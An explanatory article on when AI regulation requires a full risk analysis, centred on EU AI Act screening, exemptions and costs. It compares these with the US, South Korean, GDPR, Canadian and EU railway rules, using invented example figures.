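# When safety regulation requires a full risk analysis of an AI system

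## What is a full risk analysis, and why is it not required of every AI system?

A risk analysis is a written study of how a product could harm people, how likely and how serious that harm would be, and what the maker will do about it. Safety engineers have used formal methods for this since the 1940s, first on military equipment, and builders of nuclear power plants and passenger aircraft rely on them today. Some governments now require a similar study from companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, entered into force in August 2024, and EU lawmakers amended it in July 2026. The Act requires a full risk analysis only for "high-risk" systems, and most AI systems fall outside that class. In a full risk analysis, the maker identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, chooses measures to address them, judges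 what risk remains, and documents the whole process.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, give the example of a company repairing a roof. The steep, bare edge is a hazard, and a worker's death in a fall is the harm. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A fence along the edge lowers the risk, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk. The Act counts damage to fundamental rights as harm, alongside damage to health and safety, so the analysis should include an employer's discriminatory rejection of an applicant as well as physical injuries such as a broken leg.

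### The steps of an analysis

For example, a software firm that develops a program to rank applicants for warehouse jobs and sells it under its own name is the *provider*. A logistics company that uses the ranking to decide whom to interview is the *deployer*, the Act's term for anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional activity. The *intended purpose* is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, in this case ranking applications for warehouse work. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software among its examples of high-risk AI, so the provider has to follow Article 9, which sets out the analysis. The defects and figures in the example are invented.

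Under the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke consolidated in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider starts with the risks it knows of or can reasonably foresee when people use the program as intended. Article 9 does not prescribe a method. One option is System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering technique that Rismani and colleagues adapted to AI. The analyst first names the losses to avoid, in this case a qualified applicant losing a fair chance at a job. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls what: the developers set the scoring, the program ranks the applicants, and the recruiter picks from the top. For each action, the analyst asks when taking it, omitting it or mistiming it would be dangerous, and what could cause that.

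Suppose the program ranks good applicants low because their CVs show a two-year gap. One cause might be training data from past hires, few of whom had taken parental leave. Another might be a missing feedback loop, since nobody hears again from the applicants the recruiter never called, and so nobody notices the error. Someone who inspected only the model would probably miss the second cause.

Next the provider estimates and evaluates the risks. This step also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The logistics company might try the program on office jobs, or let it reject everyone below rank 50 even though the instructions call for a recruiter to read every CV. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes such assessments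 as difficult because AI risks depend on the scale of use, the technology, the setting and even the definition of risk. In the example, the number of people who lose an interview depends on how many employers buy the program, which the provider can only guess before launch.

Article 9 fixes an order for the measures:

1. As far as is technically feasible, the provider eliminates or reduces the risk through design, for instance by retraining the model on data without employment gaps.
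2. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it adds controls where appropriate, such as a random sample of low-ranked CVs that the recruiter must read.
3. It gives the deployer information and, where appropriate, training.

Testing helps the provider choose among these measures, and the provider must do some of it before the program goes on the market. It tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set beforehand. It might decide that equally qualified applicants with and without a gap must reach the top 50 at rates no more than two percentage points apart.

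In practice, the provider must then judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, and the Act gives it little guidance. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, notes that there are no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. Teichmann reads Article 9 using a principle from older safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the provider keeps reducing the risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), written about the draft law, suggested that providers may also want to consider their own risk appetite. A provider with a large risk appetite could stop reducing risk well before the point Teichmann describes. Article 9 uses neither phrase, and its own wording, "technically feasible", looks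 stricter than both because it doesn't mention cost. The article clearly covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information.

Before the sale the provider must also complete a *conformity assessment*, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including risk management. Depending on the system, either the provider or an outside body carries it out. After the sale the provider keeps collecting data from use and evaluates any new risks, for example that machine-translated CVs score badly. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 9 into guiding questions for recruitment systems, one of which is whether risk management continues through the system's entire life cycle, including after launch.

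### Screening comes first

Before doing a full risk analysis, the provider has to find out whether the system needs one. This shorter check is called screening, and the AI Act's rules for it are mainly in Article 6. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies when the system is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment.

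A provider can claim an exemption for a system on the list by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, and this includes programs that score individuals on their suitability for a job. Providers that use the exemption must document their reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing that registration in 2025, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept it in a shorter form.

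Screening does not require an estimate of how often the applicant-ranking program errs. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that this is because the lawmakers and the Commission already assessed the risks in the abstract, for whole classes of systems, and wrote the results into the classification criteria. The provider only checks whether its system belongs to one of those classes. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the legal criteria alone decide whether a system is high-risk, and that technical standards help only with the analysis of systems already classified that way.

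The criteria that make an analysis mandatory, the *triggers*, are different from the requirements that a high-risk system must then meet. Robustness, a measure of how well a system keeps performing under errors, faults, unusual inputs or changed conditions, is mostly something the provider examines inside the analysis. The applicant-ranking program would be high-risk even if it never failed, and frequent crashes would not make a video game opponent high-risk. Robustness helps decide whether an analysis is due only in particular cases, for instance when failures in use reveal a risk that the earlier analysis missed.

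Triggers for a full risk analysis come in three kinds. The first kind depends on the system's intended purpose, the product it belongs to and the damage its failure could do. The second depends on how the system has changed since the last assessment. The AI Act's central term here is "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The third depends on evidence, such as test results, incident reports and monitoring data. For a new system with no record of use, the provider has to rely mostly on the first kind.

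### Why regulators screen at all

One option in the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) was a law with mandatory requirements for all AI applications. The Commission preferred to bind only high-risk applications, which it put at 5% to 15% of the total, and to leave the rest to voluntary codes of conduct. It estimated that compliance would cost up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and verification another 2–5%. Industry and public authorities agreed with the narrower scope, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to object. Even under the narrower law, the Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff for supervision.

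The economic case for screening fits into a simple rule, though the Act contains no such formula. Analyse a system when

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance that the system has a serious defect, r is the share of the loss that an analysis would avert, L is the loss if nobody catches the defect, and C is the cost of the analysis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the applicant-ranking program has a 5% chance of a serious defect, that the defect would cause €2 million of loss to applicants and employers, and that an analysis would avert 60% of it. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.6 × €2 million = €60,000. If the analysis costs €12,000, it is well worth doing.

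The rule is hard to apply because p is unknown before the analysis, and estimating it is much of the analysis's purpose. An analysis that costs €12,000 is worth its cost when p is above 1%, but beforehand nobody knows whether p is 0.2% or 5%. The rule needs only the expected value of p, so a provider could take an average. If the two figures seem equally likely, the average is 2.6% and the analysis is worth doing. If the provider is 90% sure of the lower figure, the average is 0.68% and the analysis is not worth doing. Both weightings are guesses, and a provider that would rather skip the work can easily find one that lets it do so.

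How much this matters depends on the size of the loss. In the table, r stays at 60% and C at €12,000, and all the figures are again invented.

| System | Loss if the defect goes uncaught (L) | Analysis pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting-room scheduler | €20,000 | 100%, so never |
| Applicant-ranking program | €2 million | 1% |
| Controller in a water supply network | €2 billion | 0.001% |

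No value of p would justify a full risk analysis of the scheduler, but almost any value would justify one for the water controller, even if it cost a hundred times as much. The decision depends on p only for systems between these extremes, and nobody can estimate p well. This is a decent argument for screening systems by intended purpose and potential harm, which a regulator can observe from outside, and leaving p to the analysis. It also suggests that the hard disputes will be about intermediate cases such as recruitment.

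C is also less certain than it looks. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission put the direct one-off costs per application at €6,000–7,000 for compliance and €3,000–7,500 for verification. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and the think tank CEPS (2021) estimated that setting one up from scratch could cost €193,000–330,000. If €240,000 of that is charged to the applicant-ranking program alone, the break-even value of p rises from 1% to about 20%. That overstates the burden for most firms, because only companies without such a system bear the full cost, and they can spread it over later products.

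The rule has two further weaknesses. It needs a price in euros for an unfair rejection, and any such figure can be disputed. It also adds up costs and losses that fall on different people. The provider pays for the analysis, while rejected applicants bear much of the loss, so a provider that counted only its own money would do the analysis too rarely. That is a reason to require the analysis for the systems that screening picks out.

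### When the EU duties begin

Article 9 does not yet bind anyone as of December 2026, because the amending Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For machinery, separate Commission rules will impose the duties and are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

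The amendments were a response to a heavier burden than expected. The European Parliament and Council attributed this burden mainly to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Providers want the standards because a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one standard published so far, on quality management.

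The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates, from a survey of companies, that costs would be 34% higher without standards. That figure is doubtful because one can reproduce it from the published answers only by counting the 40% of respondents who gave no estimate as expecting no increase. The calculation also takes the top answer, "over 80%", as exactly 80% and uses the middle of the range for the others. If the respondents who gave no estimate are left out, the same method gives about 57%.

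If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The main exception is high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

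## Which intended uses make a full analysis mandatory?

Article 6(2) of the AI Act makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. The annex sorts these uses into eight areas, but most AI systems in those areas are not high-risk. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that only the listed uses count. The table pairs one listed use in each area with a similar use that is not high-risk. The entries come from the draft guidelines and Osborne Clarke's consolidated version of the amended Act.

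| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database | Checking a traveller's face against their own passport |
| Critical infrastructure | A safety component in a water or electricity supply | Software that only makes the supply more efficient and whose failure endangers nobody |
| Education | Deciding who gets into a university | Sorting applications by the grade applied for |
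| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Helping an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy |
| Essential services and benefits | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Detecting financial fraud |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police | An accounting firm's own checks for money laundering |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Assessing whether a traveller is a security risk | Verifying travel documents |
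| Justice and democracy | Helping a judge interpret the law | Planning the logistics of an election campaign |

The same technology can be high-risk in one use and not in another. At an automated border gate, software that compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport chip is not high-risk. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it is. The software may barely differ, but its mistakes have different consequences. If the gate fails to match a traveller with their passport, they probably have to queue for an officer. If it wrongly matches them with a wanted person, they could be arrested.

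A system's technology matters only because the Act covers AI systems and not all software. An AI system must infer how to generate its outputs, so a spreadsheet filter that removes applicants without a driving licence probably falls outside the Act.

The Commission's reasons for listing hiring are that recruitment is the main way into the labour market and that employers have more power and information than applicants. Both reasons apply to any ranking method, even when a recruiter makes the final choice, so adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list.

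### The four exceptions

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, and the provider has to show that at least one of four conditions applies:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned visa documents into text. A program that labels the documents "useful" or "less useful" does more than that.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a completed report. It may not propose a substantially different solution.
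- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual grades. It may not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that an official needs for a benefits claim. It may not recommend how to decide the claim.

The Commission treats these four conditions as the entire test for exemption. A provider cannot get an exemption by showing that its system is highly accurate, and a system that meets one of the conditions can be exempt even if some risk remains. Each condition is meant to cover systems that do not materially influence the decision, and the Commission wants authorities to read all four narrowly.

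The European Commission's *Employment* page applies the conditions to recruitment. Software that schedules interviews or checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register is exempt. A program that writes job descriptions is also exempt if a recruiter has already defined the tasks and qualifications. If the program itself works out which qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk. This distinction matters because an unnecessary degree requirement can exclude people before anyone has read their application.

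None of the four exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition in EU data protection law, under which profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or a judgement about them. The people profiled need not be the applicants. The Commission's draft describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions and could otherwise have qualified for an exemption as a detector of decision patterns. It loses the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling. A similar audit of past hiring that uses anonymised data keeps the exemption.

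The Commission would assess several components as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. A provider therefore could not avoid the rules merely by splitting its applicant-ranking program into a CV reader, a keyword matcher and a sorter, each with a narrow task. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate their actions. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure outputs that materially influence the decision.

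Authorities don't approve exemptions in advance, but they can ask for the written assessment behind one. According to the draft, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why, and why the system does no profiling.

### When an authority disagrees

Article 80 requires a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, to evaluate an exempted system's classification if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If the authority concludes that the provider was wrong, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance, which includes carrying out the full risk analysis, and it may set a deadline. If people also use the system in other member states, the authority informs those states and the Commission.

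If the provider misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on the national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. A provider that misclassified its system to escape the requirements faces a fine even if it then complies. An honest mistake therefore leads first to an order to do the work the provider should have done before launch. That is reasonable for a small firm that misread a difficult text. However, a provider with a weak but arguable case also risks little by claiming the exemption and waiting. Authorities can search the database of exempt systems for suspicious claims, but how much that deters providers will depend on whether the authorities have the staff to do it.

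### What makes a use dangerous enough to list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, provided that they belong to one of the eight areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of the systems already listed. Article 7(2) names eleven factors that it must take into account:

1. the intended purpose;
2. how widely people use the system or are likely to use it;
3. the nature and amount of the data, especially sensitive personal data;
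4. how autonomously the system acts, and whether a person can override it;
5. harm that its use has already caused, or significant concerns about such harm;
6. the potential extent of the harm, including its intensity, the number of people it could reach and whether it would fall disproportionately on one group;
7. how far the people affected depend on the outcome, especially if they cannot reasonably opt out;
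8. any imbalance of power between them and the deployer, or vulnerability due to age, knowledge or circumstances;
9. how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome;
10. the size and likelihood of the benefits;
11. how far existing EU law already offers redress or prevents the risk.

In the rule p × r × L > C, most of these factors describe L, the loss if nobody catches a defect. The record of past harm is evidence about p, the chance of a defect, but it exists only for systems already in use. The rule doesn't include the benefits, but a regulator might weigh them because the cost of an analysis could keep a useful system off the market.

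Car insurance pricing shows how the factors could conflict. Annex III lists insurance pricing only for life and health cover. To add car insurance, the Commission would have to accept that it is an "essential private service", because otherwise the use would not belong to any listed area. If it did, two facts would favour adding it: many drivers buy car insurance, and they cannot opt out because the law requires it. A fact against adding it is that an insurer can refund an excessive premium, whereas someone who cannot afford health cover may miss a treatment. But if the pricing discriminated by ethnic origin, the refund would count for less, because under Article 7(2) an adverse impact on fundamental rights is never considered easily reversible.

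The article gives no weights for the factors, so two careful officials could disagree about this case. It is also unclear whether a new use must be as risky as the least dangerous entry on the list or as a typical one.

The European Commission can also remove a use if it no longer poses significant risks and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission notes that the Act provides for a yearly review of the list. However, the Commission can add uses only within the eight areas. If a dangerous use emerged outside them, the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the Act.

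### Broad marketing and the office assistant

Classification by purpose is harder for general-purpose systems. The Act defines a system's intended purpose through the provider's own documents, so the maker of a general-purpose assistant could try to avoid the high-risk class with one sentence in its terms of service. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft is meant to prevent this. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. A disclaimer does not help if the provider promotes the excluded uses elsewhere. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials".

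The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it "may set a high bar". The firm points out that many providers advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions.

Suppose a company sells an AI office assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents. Recruiters at the logistics company from the earlier example paste in forty CVs for a warehouse job and ask the assistant which five people to interview. Whether anyone must carry out a full risk analysis depends largely on what the seller wrote about the assistant's intended use.

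If the seller's website offers "one assistant for every team, from finance to HR" while its terms of service forbid use in hiring, the assistant is high-risk under the draft. The seller should have done the full analysis before launch.

If the website, the contract and the instructions all limit the assistant to correspondence and tell customers not to evaluate applicants with it, the assistant is not high-risk. Recruiters who evaluate applicants with it anyway are using it outside its intended purpose. Even if the seller can easily foresee this misuse, it has no duty under Article 9 to analyse it, because that article applies only to systems that are already high-risk. Article 80 doesn't apply to the seller either, because it concerns providers that claim one of the four exceptions, and this seller has claimed none and registered nothing. An authority could still act under Article 79, but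 only if it had sufficient reason to think that the assistant presents a risk.

Under Article 25, an employer or anyone else who changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. If the logistics company writes a standard prompt that scores every CV from 1 to 10 and tells all its recruiters to use it, it has arguably given the assistant a new purpose. It is much less clear that one recruiter does so by trying the assistant on a single batch of CVs. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may answer this. If the employer becomes the provider, it has to analyse a system whose training data it has probably never seen.

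The wording of the request matters too. Putting forty CVs into the same format can be exempt. Asking for each applicant's years of forklift experience probably doesn't make a full analysis mandatory either, since the Commission accepts that tools which only present facts may fall outside the list. Asking for the best five is an evaluation of the applicants and, in all likelihood, profiling. A recruiter can make all three requests within a minute in the same chat. If an applicant uses the assistant to improve a CV before sending it, that use is outside the list because the employer doesn't control it and it isn't part of the selection process.

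Paragraph 12 may not remain in its present form. The draft describes foreseeable misuse as, by definition, a use outside the intended purpose. Yet it also treats high-risk uses as intended, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" and the provider has not consistently excluded them. A provider could argue in court that the Act's definition requires it to specify a use, and that leaving a use unmentioned in a brochure does not do so. The Commission's best reply is that a provider that advertises a product for every purpose has specified all of them.

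The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and took comments until 23 June. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have adopted a final version. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for adoption. The final guidelines will not be binding either, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still matter, because Article 80 requires authorities to assess contested exemptions using both the Act's conditions and the Commission's guidelines.

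### Two tests that look at the effect

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems before deployment and complete an AI impact assessment. An AI system is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, but an agency can document why a particular use does not meet the definition.

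What the seller wrote about the office assistant does not matter under this test. If the recruiters worked for a federal agency and relied mainly on the assistant's ranking, the use would be high-impact, and the duty would fall on the agency, which knows how its staff use the tool. That avoids the gap in the EU case. But "principal basis" looks narrower than the Commission's reading of the AI Act, under which a system need only appreciably influence a hiring decision. An agency could argue that the ranking was only one of several inputs. The memorandum also does not cover private employers.

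South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, classifies a system as "high-impact" if it operates in a listed field, such as energy, drinking water, health care, hiring or loan screening, and may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Companies must check in advance whether their system qualifies, and they can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. A provider in the EU can put questions to the Commission's AI Act service desk or to a market surveillance authority, but under the draft the provider remains responsible for the assessment.

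| | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Providers and deployers, public and private | Federal agencies | AI businesses |
| What decides | A listed intended purpose, unless an exception applies | The role of the output in a decision and the effect of that decision | A listed field and a significant effect |
| Who judges first | The provider | The agency | The business, which can ask the ministry to confirm |

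The EU test is the easiest to apply before launch because it needs no estimate of how significant the effect on people will be, but this also makes it depend more on what the provider writes down. A combined test seems possible in principle. The provider's stated purpose would determine at launch whether a full analysis is required, and a deployer would have to do its own screening if it used the output as a main basis for a listed kind of decision. Article 25 partly does this, but only if the deployer's conduct counts as changing the purpose.

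### Can people apply the list consistently?

The best-known attempt to classify real systems is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI use in companies, reviewed 106 AI systems from various business functions. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, above the 5% to 15% that the Commission had estimated in 2021. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the sample came from companies and did not represent all AI applications.

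The study also predates the final Act and the Commission's draft guidelines, which include many worked examples, so the share of undecided cases may well be lower today. It measured how often the classifiers were unsure. It would be more useful to know how often two providers independently reach the same answer about the same system, because a provider can be quite certain and still disagree with the authority.

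The Commission's examples suggest that some of the boundaries are hard to apply. In one, the Commission exempts a system that organises information from CVs into a searchable database. It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The mistake is harmless because either condition is enough for an exemption, and the draft acknowledges that both can apply to the same task. A disagreement between two providers about whether a CV summary presents facts or assesses the applicant would matter more. For example, a summary that starts with a two-year employment gap can keep the applicant from getting an interview even if it contains only facts.

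### Is the list too broad?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) accuses the EU of over-regulating and of demanding too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the July 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought the EU more time. That is largely right for the uses discussed here. The four exceptions and the entries on employment are the same as in 2024, and the main change for their providers is that the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The amendments did narrow the high-risk class in one respect, by clarifying which parts of a product count as safety components.

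The objection is strongest for borderline uses. The Commission counts an online platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for consumers as a recruitment system, so a website that helps people find a plumber falls into the same legal class as software that evaluates evidence for the police. The Act sets no minimum size for listed uses. A platform with thirty plumbers needs the same full risk analysis as one with thirty thousand, although the possible loss is far smaller and the analysis may cost about as much. Legislators consider the number of people affected when they decide whether to list a use, but once it is listed, a provider cannot avoid the analysis by showing that its system affects few people.

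One argument for a broad list is that the people an AI system harms often don't know it was the cause. A plumber whom a ranking system places on page five may lose most of their income without learning why, and a rejected applicant rarely finds out that a program was involved. These people rarely complain, so a regulator that waited for evidence of harm before listing a use might wait a long time. The provider also has a reason to judge its own system harmless, because it bears little of the loss.

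These arguments are strong for programs that rank applicants for large employers, and Raposo's general charge does not refute them. They are weaker for the thirty plumbers. An exemption for systems that affect few people would address much of the objection in that case. Article 6(6) already lets the Commission add conditions to the four exceptions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. The exemption would need a safeguard, because a platform can gain users quickly after launch, and even a small one may be the main source of work for the people on it.

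## Can a score or a checklist decide whether a full analysis is needed?

The AI Act lists uses regardless of size. Other rules combine several criteria, so size, novelty or the worst possible outcome can change whether a full analysis is needed. EU data protection law uses the number of criteria a project meets, and the Canadian government adds up points. European railway companies judge six criteria together without a formula. At US nuclear plants, meeting one of eight criteria is enough.

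### Data protection: two criteria out of nine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment resembles a full risk analysis but must also cover whether the use of the data is necessary and proportionate. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must carry it out. For the applicant-ranking program, the controller is normally the logistics company, whereas Article 9 of the AI Act binds the software firm.

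Article 35 of the GDPR gives only three examples of high risk, such as large-scale monitoring of public places. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) therefore set out nine criteria. The working party was the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines in 2018. The criteria are:

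1. evaluating or scoring people, including profiling and prediction;
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
3. systematic monitoring;
4. sensitive or highly personal data;
5. large scale;
6. combining datasets in ways that people would not expect;
7. data about vulnerable people, including employees and others with little power against the controller;
8. innovative use of technology;
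9. processing that keeps people from exercising a right, using a service or entering a contract.

A project that meets two of these criteria usually needs an assessment. Meeting one can be enough, and the working party recommends an assessment whenever it is unclear whether the project needs one. Planned safeguards do not reduce the number of criteria a project meets.

The logistics company meets the first criterion because it scores applicants, and the ninth because a low rank can prevent someone from getting an employment contract. It probably also meets the seventh, because employers have power over applicants. Its meeting-room scheduler might meet only the seventh, since it holds employees' data. The count can also distinguish a platform with thirty plumbers from one with thirty thousand. Both score people, but the large one almost certainly meets a second criterion, scale. The small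 one needs an assessment only if something else applies, such as the plumbers' dependence on the platform.

Counting criteria can give odd results. The working party illustrates both the first and the ninth criterion with a bank that checks its customers against a credit reference database, so one practice can meet the two criteria that make an assessment due. But an individual doctor's patient records also meet two criteria, sensitive data and vulnerable people, and the working party thinks the doctor probably doesn't need an assessment. A hospital does, because it also handles patient data on a large scale.

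The two-criteria threshold is therefore a rule of thumb. A controller that meets two criteria can still decide against an assessment if it documents its reasons and records its data protection officer's view. If the decision is wrong, the fine can reach €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 35 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. National authorities now publish their own lists of processing that requires an assessment. According to Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), a single EU-wide list would replace these national lists. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the data protection authorities support common lists but are concerned about letting the Commission modify them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups,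 warns that longer lists of exempt processing could weaken preventive safeguards.

These changes are not yet law. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states' governments had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they then had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The two-criteria guideline still applies. If the reform passes, an EU list could settle common cases in advance, and controllers would need to count criteria mainly for uses that no list mentions.

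### Canada: a score out of 169

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for every system under the directive. A department answers the questions when it starts designing the system and again before putting it into use, then publishes the final result. The score determines how much scrutiny the system receives.

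The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page describes the version in force, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw score of at most 169 points. The table's last column gives invented scores for a program that helps officials assess disability benefit claims.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Benefits program |
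|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| **Raw score** | **65** | **169** | **94** |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. They affect the result only if the department earns at least 80% of those points:

current score = raw score, if the mitigation score is below 80%

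current score = 0.85 × raw score, if the mitigation score is 80% or more

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. Level I ("little to no impact") goes up to 25%, Level II ("moderate") runs from 26% to 50%, Level III ("high") runs from 51% to 75%, and Level IV ("very high") starts at 76%. Requirements such as peer review and human involvement become stricter at higher levels.

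With 61 mitigation points (79.2%), the benefits program gets no deduction. Its score stays at 94, or 55.6% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. With 62 points (80.5%), its score falls to 0.85 × 94 = 79.9, or 47.3%, which puts it in Level II. One extra mitigation point lowers the program's rating from "high impact" to "moderate impact", although its decisions about claimants are the same.

The deduction can never move a system down by more than one level, and it gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early. But it is crude because it applies to the whole raw score, regardless of which risks the safeguards address, so strong privacy measures can help offset points for unfair refusals. A department could also earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because the consultation questions are worth only 10 of the 77 points.

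Many systems fall well short of the mitigation score needed for the deduction. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage the employment insurance workload show a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. With no deduction, the current score stayed at 30, which put the system in Level I, where peer review is not required.

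The questionnaire has grown over time. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress. Revisions let the team add risks it missed before, but they also make old and new scores harder to compare.

### Railways: six criteria and no formula

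EU railway law requires a decision on whether a change to the railway is "significant". Unless a member state has its own rule, Article 4 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) leaves the first decision to the *proposer*, the organisation in charge of the change. If the change does not affect safety, the proposer can stop there. If it does, the proposer uses expert judgement to weigh six criteria.

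Suppose a train company wants to install an AI obstacle detector that uses cameras to spot people, cars and fallen trees on the track. In one version, the detector only warns the driver, who still watches the track. In the other, it takes over watching the track and applies the brakes itself. The table applies the six criteria to both versions.

| Criterion | Detector warns the driver | Detector replaces the driver's lookout |
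|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | The driver may still see the obstacle and brake | The train hits a lorry at full speed and derails |
| Novelty | New to this operator, even if others use it | New to the operator and probably to much of the sector |
| Complexity | A camera, a computer and an alarm | Links to the brakes, plus new rules for restarting the train |
| Monitoring | Drivers can report obstacles that the detector missed | A miss may go unnoticed unless the train hits something |
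| Reversibility | The operator switches the detector off | Difficult once the operator has reassigned its drivers |
| Earlier changes | A recent rise in the speed limit has lengthened braking distances | The same rise leaves the detector less time to react |

An expert would almost certainly call the second version significant based on the consequence of failure alone. Experts could disagree about the first version because Article 4 sets no weights or minimum number of criteria. One might stress that the driver still watches the track, while another might expect drivers to pay less attention once they trust the alarm.

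If the change is significant, the operator must follow the regulation's full risk management process, and an independent assessment body checks the work. If it is not, the operator still has to manage the risk under its ordinary safety procedures and keep documents that justify its decision. The criteria therefore mainly determine how formal the analysis is and whether an outsider reviews it.

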